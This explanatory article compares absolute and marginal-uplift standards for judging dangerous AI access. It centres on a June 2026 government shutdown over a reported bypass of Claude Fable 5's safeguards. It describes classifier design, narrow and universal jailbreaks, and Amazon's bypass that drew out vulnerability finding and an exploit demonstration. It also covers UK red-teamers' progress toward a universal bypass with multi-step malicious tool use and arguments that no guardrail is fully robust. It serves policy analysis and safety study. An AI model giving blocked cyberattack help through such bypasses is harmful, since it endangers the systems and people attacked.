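# Absolute and Marginal-Uplift Standards for Judging Dangerous Access to AI Models

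## Safeguards, bypasses and the two standards

The absolute standard and the marginal-uplift standard are two ways of judging how dangerous it is for people to have access to an AI model. Under the absolute standard, access is dangerous if it makes misuse possible, or if the danger exceeds some fixed level, whatever other tools exist. Under the marginal-uplift standard, access is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what attackers could do without it. Both standards are relevant when someone bypasses a developer's safeguards against misuse, and when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download.

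The two standards often lead to the same judgment. A model that could walk a novice through making a nerve agent, when no comparable help existed elsewhere, would fail both. The standards give different results when a model provides help that sounds dangerous but that an attacker could easily get elsewhere. This was the central issue in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, over a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass gave users nothing that weaker models could not.

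### How developers guard a model

The models at issue are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, increasingly, operate a computer for the user. Some of what they learn would help a criminal. Developers can filter some of this out of the training text, but the same knowledge usually has good uses too, and a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help a vaccine researcher. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the industry body's members therefore rely more on controlling what a finished model does. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help.

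One safeguard, refusal training, is built into the model itself. After the initial training, developers train the model further to decline certain requests by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that human or AI raters prefer. This changes the model's behavior but leaves its knowledge more or less intact, so an unusual prompt can sometimes still get the knowledge out.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate and usually smaller AI systems that check the traffic between user and model and block whatever looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a design in which a detector that uses very little computation checks the model's internal computations during every exchange. If the exchange looks suspicious, it goes to a stronger classifier, which checks the request and the answer together. In Anthropic's own tests, the first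 generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation required by 23.7%. The newer version adds only about 1%, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin annoys legitimate users. It also means that a blocked request is not necessarily dangerous, which matters a good deal when someone gets one past the classifiers.

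Account checks screen the user rather than the conversation. Under an approach called trusted access, a developer verifies who someone is and gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of verified medical researchers who may discuss pathogens more freely than the public can. Developers also monitor conversations after they happen, by searching logs for patterns of misuse that the classifiers missed and having staff read some of the flagged conversations. People judge ambiguous cases better than software does, but they are slow, and many users don't want strangers reading their chats.

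No single layer is reliable, and developers count on an attacker having to beat several of them.

### Narrow and universal bypasses

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. Bypasses vary widely in scope. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines a bypass as universal if the same added text draws out forbidden answers to many different requests, even in unrelated fields. A narrow bypass works for only one or a few prompts. "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days, was universal because users could attach it to questions about hacking, weapons or sex, and ChatGPT would answer them all.

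Anthropic draws the line in roughly the same place, and in its scheme a universal bypass unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. It adds a lowest category for minor bypasses, which only get a request through the safety margin, so the user gets past the safeguard but obtains something that was probably harmless anyway.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) warn in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a narrow bypass is still dangerous if it works in a high-risk field. Someone who wants to build one particular weapon doesn't need the bypass to work on other topics.

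Universal bypasses still turn up in leading models. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that Gleave runs, tested four models under identical conditions to measure what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. Within a week of that result, however, Barton-Cooper and Gleave were citing a universal bypass that had drawn cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against bypasses. If that is right, we learn little from another bypass until somebody works out how much harm it allows.

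### A flaw in an online shop

Many of the disputes about bypasses concern cybersecurity, so this section uses a few terms from that field. A small online shop, for example, might use a free add-on that lets customers attach photos to their reviews, which the owner has not updated in two years. The old version never checks that an uploaded file is a photo, so a visitor could upload a program and the shop's server would run it. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let someone break its security.

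A tester hired by the owner might upload a proof of concept, such as a program that only displays the word "hello", to show that the danger is real. A thief might instead upload a program that copies the customers' addresses. This is an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability to attack the system. The two can differ very little, since a thief who obtained the tester's file might only need to change what it does once it is running.

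Security knowledge is called dual use because security testers and criminal hackers need much the same knowledge. Anthropic describes all security capabilities as dual use to some degree in its draft framework for grading bypasses, published after the Fable 5 dispute. According to Anthropic, legitimate hacking differs from criminal hacking in who does the work and with what authorisation. A model that has only the text of a conversation has no good way to check either. Some requests lean clearly towards one use, and Anthropic aims to block all help with ransomware and to allow help with installing security updates. Finding vulnerabilities falls in the wide range between these.

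### One case, two verdicts

Suppose the developer of a commercial model has set its classifiers to block requests to find vulnerabilities. A user bypasses them, gives the model the shop's code, and receives a clear explanation of the photo flaw. The flaw is old and public, and every free scanner (a program that checks a website for known flaws) detects it in a few minutes.

This is a failure by the absolute standard, regardless of the scanners. The developer meant to block the request, but the model answered it, and the user now knows a way into the shop.

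Under the marginal-uplift standard, the model's answer added almost no danger. The standard measures what a model adds to a baseline of tools, information and models that attackers presumably already have. Here the baseline includes the scanner, so the uplift may be only a couple of minutes saved and a more readable explanation of the flaw. Blocking the answer would not have protected the shop, because a thief could have run a scanner, and it would have denied the explanation to an owner who wanted to fix the problem.

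The absolute standard also has a milder form, in which the developer tolerates some misuse and draws a fixed line at a higher level of danger. If the line were at attacks on power grids and banks, the photo flaw would fall below it because a small shop is a small target, whether or not scanners existed. The standards therefore differ mainly in whether alternatives count, rather than in how strict they are, since a marginal test can be very strict when the baseline contains no alternatives.

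Versions of both ideas are older than the current disputes. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount of risk and marginal risk as a difference from some baseline. AI companies lean towards the marginal standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recommends company safety frameworks especially for risks where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries instead check their systems against acceptance criteria that they set in advance. The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* illustrates the intuition behind the absolute standard with the example of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly, which is not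 excused by the existence of another equally careless laboratory.

The two standards also require different evidence. To reach an absolute verdict on the shop, a reviewer only needs to read the conversation and know what the developer intended to block. For a marginal verdict, someone has to run the scanners on the same shop, and preferably a few rival models too. The marginal verdict can therefore change over time even if the model doesn't. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find it at that point, a bypass that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same bypass today scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

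In practice people mix the two standards freely. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known hacker claimed to have bypassed it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that the hacker had coaxed the model past its refusals without defeating the classifiers, and that the answers that really came from Fable 5 contained only public information. The claim about the classifiers concerns the absolute standard, while the claim about public information matters only under the marginal one. Anthropic could have been right about either claim and wrong about the other.

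### Output, technique and release

The verdicts on the shop so far concern a single answer. People also judge the bypass that produced an answer and the developer's decision to release the model, and these three judgments are easy to confuse.

The explanation of the photo flaw helps a thief very little, but the bypass behind it might help a great deal. The same prompt might also get the model to write working exploits for flaws that no scanner can find. Investigators who looked only at the answer would miss this, so they would have to try the technique on harder requests. A narrow or unreliable technique can also produce a serious result. Anthropic grades a bypass partly on how many different tasks it works for, but a single severe output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, can raise the grade by itself.

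Researchers who measure bypasses run into the same difficulty. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to comply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that this one number lumps together how fully the model complied, how harmful the result was and what resources the attempt took. A technique could succeed nine times out of ten and yield only trivial information. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the attack method from the risk, which combines the likelihood of a harmful outcome with its severity.

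A serious bypass does not by itself show that the developer was wrong to release the model. Monitoring may catch the people who use it, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can retrain a classifier or cut off an account. A universal bypass of a weak model may not unlock much. Members of the Frontier Model Forum base the decision on residual risk, the risk that remains once all the safeguards are in place, and what counts as acceptable depends partly on who gets access. Two releases of the same model can therefore deserve different verdicts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

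The absence of known bypasses also does not show that a release is safe. Open-weight models are the clearest case. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a model's weights as the parameters that determine how it generates outputs, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download and run a copy. The copy comes without the developer's account checks and logs, and whoever runs it can leave out the classifiers. It does come with refusal training, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, further training can undo that, sometimes with only dozens of examples. Users who can remove the safeguards do not need a bypass, so the number of known bypasses is a poor measure of the danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

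A release can be harmful even if each output is harmless on its own. Saving a thief two minutes on one shop makes no real difference, but saving two minutes on each of 100,000 shops adds up to more than 3,300 hours, or over a year and a half of full-time work. Most of that saving disappears if thieves can automate a scanner instead, but somebody would have to check. Each new model may also add only a little to what the last one allowed, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in total risk.

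## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos only to a small group of American companies. Mythos could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into complete attacks without human help. The companies were meant to use it to repair their own software first, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was Anthropic's attempt to offer a model of the same class to the public. The June dispute was about whether Fable 5's safeguards prevented the public from gaining access to Mythos's capabilities.

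### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners the same day. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111 that were to receive Mythos. One of them was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

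Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days. Its researchers found a bypass that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding on a call about another matter with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model, including those from other labs.

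Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

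The government did not publish the letter, but reporters saw copies. News Times (2026), reprinting Bloomberg, reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries deploying the models. Both reports can be true, because the military risk is one of the letter's two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's law firm summary *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and citing a legal ground does not explain what had gone wrong with Fable 5.

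### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved US organisations. He wrote in a letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". Fable 5 remained unavailable. Most agencies had cleared it by the next day, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

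The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This is understandable because only a short list of vetted companies could use it, and that restriction is itself a safeguard that doesn't depend on a classifier.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, the German broadcaster DW reported. Fable 5 was back on 1 July. Bove (2026) calls the arrangement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

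### The administration's case

The fullest public account from the government's side came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who still advised it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote on 13 June that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. His criticism was fair, because Anthropic had spent two months saying that models of this class were too dangerous for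 the general public.

The strongest factual claim, which appeared in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, was that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

A lot of the government's complaint was about Anthropic's conduct. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source says the company at first insisted that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that White House officials told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of asking. People close to Anthropic deny most of this.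 They say the company had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5, never refused a fix, and was given a 90-minute deadline with no details.

Nearly all of these accounts come from anonymous people on one side or the other, and the public record doesn't settle who was right. That question matters less for judging the danger than the coverage suggested, because a company can respond rudely or promptly to a reported bypass regardless of how serious it is.

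The White House may also have had a motive unrelated to Amazon. According to Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got hold of Mythos. Anthropic told the same outlet that officials never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the bypass.

### Anthropic's case

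Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that it had watched a demonstration of the technique, and that it had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said that other public models could find them too, without a bypass, and that none of the bypasses disclosed to it so far gave any "Mythos-specific uplift".

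It also objected to the standard itself. Every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass, it argued, so a rule that one such bypass justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at every leading lab.

On 30 June, Anthropic published evidence for the comparison. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, and it named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

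A marginal verdict needs this kind of test, and hardly anyone else in the dispute produced one. But Anthropic ran it on its own behalf, while its best product was off the market, and published no success rates or numbers of attempts. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries "could" find it, but is less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, not what else they might have got with the same technique.

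### Moussouris and the open letter

Amazon declined to discuss its report. The only outside expert known to have read it in those first days was Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and set up the Pentagon's first programme for paying hackers to report flaws. Anthropic had sent her the report and asked what she thought.

According to Moussouris's account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code they had planted flaws in. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. It complied with a request that Moussouris considers everyday defensive work, and the researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. She concluded that this was not a bypass and that nobody could fix it without making the model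 worse for defenders.

She described the method differently to the news site TechCrunch. Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models* quotes her as calling it "a guardrail bypass technique" and adding that models without Fable 5's guardrails often answer the direct question, so they need no bypass. This description fits the facts better, because Fable 5 had refused to look for the flaws and then found them when asked another way. She was consistent in both accounts on the separate question of whether this added anything to what people could already do.

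On Sunday 14 June Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the controls. It had over 40 signatures that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 within days (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Much of the letter is about the harm to defenders. On the bypass, the signatories wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi could all do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do.

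That list overlaps heavily with the one Anthropic published two weeks later. The signatories are reliable sources on the baseline because they use these tools at work, but Moussouris says her colleagues signed before reading the report, which makes them poor sources on the bypass.

### What did the bypass unlock?

The first disagreement is about the facts. If Fox Business was right, the bypass gave ordinary users the full hacking ability of Mythos. According to Anthropic, Moussouris and Stamos, it gave them some help with finding flaws and one proof of concept.

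Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. He said nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and get back all its security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming anyone could. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, likewise concluded from Moussouris's description that the technique had not unlocked Mythos's most powerful capabilities.

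The published evidence favours this narrower reading. No official has described an output from Amazon's tests that goes beyond the vulnerabilities and the one demonstration. But the tests, as Moussouris describes them, could hardly have revealed more, because giving a model short pieces of code with known or planted flaws only shows whether it finds those flaws. Learning whether the same technique would also have produced a working attack on a bank would require trying it on much harder tasks. If Amazon or the government did so, they haven't published the result.

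Anthropic offers one piece of outside support, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body that examined Fable 5's safeguards as they stood before and after the dispute. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would count for a lot because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, but the wording is Anthropic's.

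A British result that got much less attention than Amazon's seems to be stronger evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were weak. Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal bypass of Fable 5. Within a few hours they had malicious answers to single questions. After two more days the model would sometimes carry out several malicious steps with software tools. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the post but conflates it with Amazon's separate finding. Anthropic maintained throughout June that nobody had found a universal bypass, which is consistent with "substantial progress" towards one. Still, a model that sometimes takes malicious actions in sequence seems more worrying than one that explains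 old flaws, as in Amazon's finding.

### Does it matter that other models can do it?

The second disagreement is about which standard to apply, and it matters in practice only if Anthropic is right about the facts. If the bypass had really given access to Mythos, it would have been unacceptable under both standards, because no other public model offered anything comparable. If it gave access only to what Haiku 4.5 could already do, there were no grounds for a recall under the marginal standard, but under a strict absolute standard Fable 5 had still done something its developer meant to block.

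No official has set out the standard the government applied, so it has to be inferred from scattered remarks, which are not all consistent.

Anthropic made its comparison with other models by phone on 12 June. Herrera and Nolan report that officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. The officials may have thought that other models were irrelevant, or they may not have believed the comparison. Herrera and Nolan also cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass. That would be the strictest form of the absolute standard, and no current model could meet it.

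An unnamed official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. This rule is closer to the milder absolute standard than to a marginal test, because it sets a fixed line at a high level of danger. In June 2026 a marginal test would have drawn the line in about the same place, since Mythos was ahead of every other model. The results would differ once several rivals reached the same level, because each would still need clearance under the official's rule, while under a marginal test each new model would matter less than the one before.

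The rule is also about models, whereas Anthropic was arguing about a bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, took the same position before a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). On this view, the danger was Mythos itself, not Amazon's few minor flaws, and the bypass mattered because it suggested that the barrier in front of Mythos might not hold. This position is more reasonable than the one Anthropic was rebutting, but it requires evidence about the barrier, and none of the officials supplied any in public.

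The open letter's signatories understood the government differently. Kahn quotes them as saying its justification was that Fable 5 provides a "unique 'uplift' of capabilities" beyond other models. If that was the justification, everyone was using the marginal standard and disagreed only about the facts, but Sacks and Kessler did not describe the justification that way.

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to any one model, whether unrestricted models also had it, and whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard. They also asked for the results (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A month later, a House member pressed Kessler on whether his bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler pointed to CAISI and said that the government makes its own independent assessments.

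### The safety margin and the new classifier

Anthropic says Fable 5 had blocked such ordinary work because its classifiers have a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block as a precaution. The requests that the classifiers are meant to stop lie beyond this margin and are either clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, or ambiguous, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the Amazon bypass fell within the margin and gave access only to routine defensive work.

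"Only the safety margin" is a slightly generous description. Anthropic's own example of an ambiguous request is finding security vulnerabilities, which is what Amazon got Fable 5 to do. Under Anthropic's scheme, the bypass arguably went through the margin and into the ambiguous zone behind it. It would still be a minor bypass, because Anthropic's definition allows for an occasional step into ambiguous behaviour.

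Comparing models at the margin shows a problem with judging a model by whether its blocks hold. If a developer blocks very little, users have little to bypass. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, but nobody reported a bypass of Kimi as a scandal. Counting broken blocks would make the most cautious developer look the worst, and the easiest way to improve the score would be to stop blocking requests.

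Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway, working with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the first part, at least for this technique. She had a point about the second, because Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it has not said how much more often.

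This was a real fix by the absolute standard, and it gave Sacks what he had asked for on 13 June. But it is hard to see what marginal benefit came with the extra false alarms, unless the technique could have done more than Amazon used it to do. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

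## The absolute standard and the case for it

Supporters of the absolute standard think developers should ignore an attacker's other options when judging whether access to a model is dangerous. Whether Fable 5's new classifier is worth its false alarms depends on whether they are right. Supporters disagree about what a developer has to prevent, so the standard has at least three versions.

### Three versions

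Under the no-output rule, a model fails if anyone can get it to produce something its developer prohibits. But the list of prohibited outputs can depend on comparisons with other tools. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block ransomware, log tampering and sabotage of power and water systems, whatever other tools exist. It also wants them to block "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, and enforcing that prohibition requires knowing what those models can do.

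Under the no-serious-misuse rule, a model fails only if someone could use it to cause serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital. Minor violations no longer matter, but a reviewer must predict what a determined person could do with the model, which is much harder than reading what it wrote.

The milder version sets a fixed limit on either capability or expected harm, as some proposed laws do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limits on risk more principled than limits on capability but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to decide how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. Developers often add a second threshold. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a model that crosses the capability threshold could enable extreme harm without further safeguards,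 and the second threshold is used to decide whether the model is safe to deploy with those safeguards.

A model can pass one version of the standard and fail another. Suppose a bypass gets a model to write a script that deletes entries from a server's logs. The model fails the no-output rule because log tampering is on the developer's list, but it passes the no-serious-misuse rule because the script helps an intruder hide but doesn't get anyone into the server.

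Suppose a skilled team could also, with months of effort, get the model to help shut down a hospital's computers. The model then fails the no-serious-misuse rule as well, but it might still pass a limit on expected harm. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year and the damage would be $500 million, the expected harm is $500,000 a year, which is below a limit of $1 million. The model could still fail a capability limit. If the developer sets that limit at the ability to shut down a hospital and tests the model with its safeguards off, the model fails even if nobody ever finds a way around the safeguards.

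### Why ignore the alternatives?

One argument for the absolute standard is that a developer is responsible for the harm people do with its model, even if they could have used another. A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he will stab isn't excused because the shop next door also sells knives. *Marginal risk is BS* adds that pointing to other developers is anti-cooperative, because developers ought to be coordinating to avoid building AI that poses unacceptable risks. The post also argues that, because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should, naively, be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total is far too high, even a tenth of it is probably too high.

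The arithmetic works only if removing one developer removes its share of the risk. For deliberate misuse it often won't, because an attacker who is refused by one model can try another. A government deciding whether to recall a model also mostly needs to know how dangerous the model is, rather than how much blame its developer bears. The premise is more plausible for harms that don't involve a determined attacker. Williams and colleagues give the example of bad health advice. The harm from it probably grows with the number of users, so a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival did is likely to increase the total.

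Another argument is that nobody knows the baseline when the decision is due. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes, by its side's account, and it published its detailed comparison with other models 18 days later. Company policies don't settle the baseline in advance. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

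But a limit on expected harm also needs uncertain estimates, and sometimes a baseline. Under an example limit in the summary of *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a certain amount of damage must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points. Measuring that increase requires a baseline. Only the no-output rule avoids this problem, because it measures compliance with a list of prohibited outputs rather than danger. Uncertainty about the baseline also doesn't justify assuming that attackers have no other resources.

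The premise that best explains the government's alarm over Fable 5 is that even a bypass that reached something harmless shows the safeguard can fail. Next time it may fail on something worse. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the same safeguard protects both the harmless and the more dangerous material. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Someone who saw only the ten-minute break would have badly underestimated the biological safeguards.

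*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, has mixed evidence on whether a bypass that works in one field will work in others. An expert's attacks produced ten universal bypasses for biology on Grok 4.3, and the same attacks produced none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. However, many of the expert's bypasses worked in three or more fields. A harmless bypass is therefore a fairly weak reason to recall a model before anyone has tried the same technique on harder requests.

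Finally, a fixed line is supposed to be harder to argue away. If a developer compares each model with the last, it can defend a long series of small steps towards something it would never have accepted at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a slippery slope, although it accepts marginal risk as useful for comparing a model with standard tools such as internet searches. Williams and colleagues add that standards can collapse suddenly when one company defects and many others lower their safeguards in response.

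Companies can also move fixed lines. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, compares older and newer wordings. One threshold used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. It now covers only a model that "has been used" that way, so the company crosses the line only after such use has occurred. Another framework ruled out external release of a model that reached the "high" risk level, but a later version allows release once mitigations reduce the risk. xAI, the company behind Grok, had set a numerical limit that required a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. The later text describes acceptance criteria for each identified risk, with a margin of security.

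A weaker form of the premise still holds. A company can rewrite a published line, but outsiders can catch the change by comparing the two versions, as *Silent Revision* did. It is much harder for them to notice when a company quietly changes which rival models it compares its own with.

### If every safeguard can fail

Anthropic's main complaint in June was that a rule against any bypass would stop every leading lab from releasing models. This is a serious problem for the no-output rule. It is also a problem for the no-serious-misuse rule, because if a model is capable of grave harm, a single failure in a dangerous area may be enough to violate it.

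The practical evidence supports Anthropic's position. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which thousands of people attacked 24 models. Even against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, 0.3% of attempts succeeded.

A mathematical argument also supports the absolute standard, though it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, extended a well-known result in logic to the guardrails on AI systems. He summarized the result as showing that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the work in May 2026, and NIST announced it on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out.

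The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a later form of this theorem, about the length of computer programs, in its argument.

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt makes a longer one that the policy should also block.
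2. Choose a number *n*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Treat the guardrail as a checker that verifies proofs, and suppose it could verify this statement for some blocked prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order of length, stops at the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof, and outputs that prompt.
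4. Most of this program stays the same whatever *n* is. Only the number *n* itself takes more room as it grows, about log₂ *n* bits, so a million takes 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. But the program outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

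The proof does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker can't verify how long a program has to be to print a prompt, but that length has nothing to do with whether the prompt is dangerous. The prompts in the proof are also, by definition, ones that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would make the model unusable, but it would meet all the theorem's conditions and nobody could get past it.

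The claim about bypasses rests on an informal argument in the same paper. People can disguise a request in endless ways, through ambiguity, fiction or a gradual change of subject, and a finite set of rules can't anticipate them all. Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so a complete list of the bad ones exists in principle, but Vassilev points out that Earth doesn't have the resources to test every possible prompt. The argument is plausible and fits the contest results. An earlier paper, *[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024), argues that no perfect bypass classifier can exist without a fixed, deterministic definition of alignment. It also argues that a weaker model can't consistently tell when someone has bypassed a stronger one, which would be a problem because classifiers are usually smaller than the models they guard.

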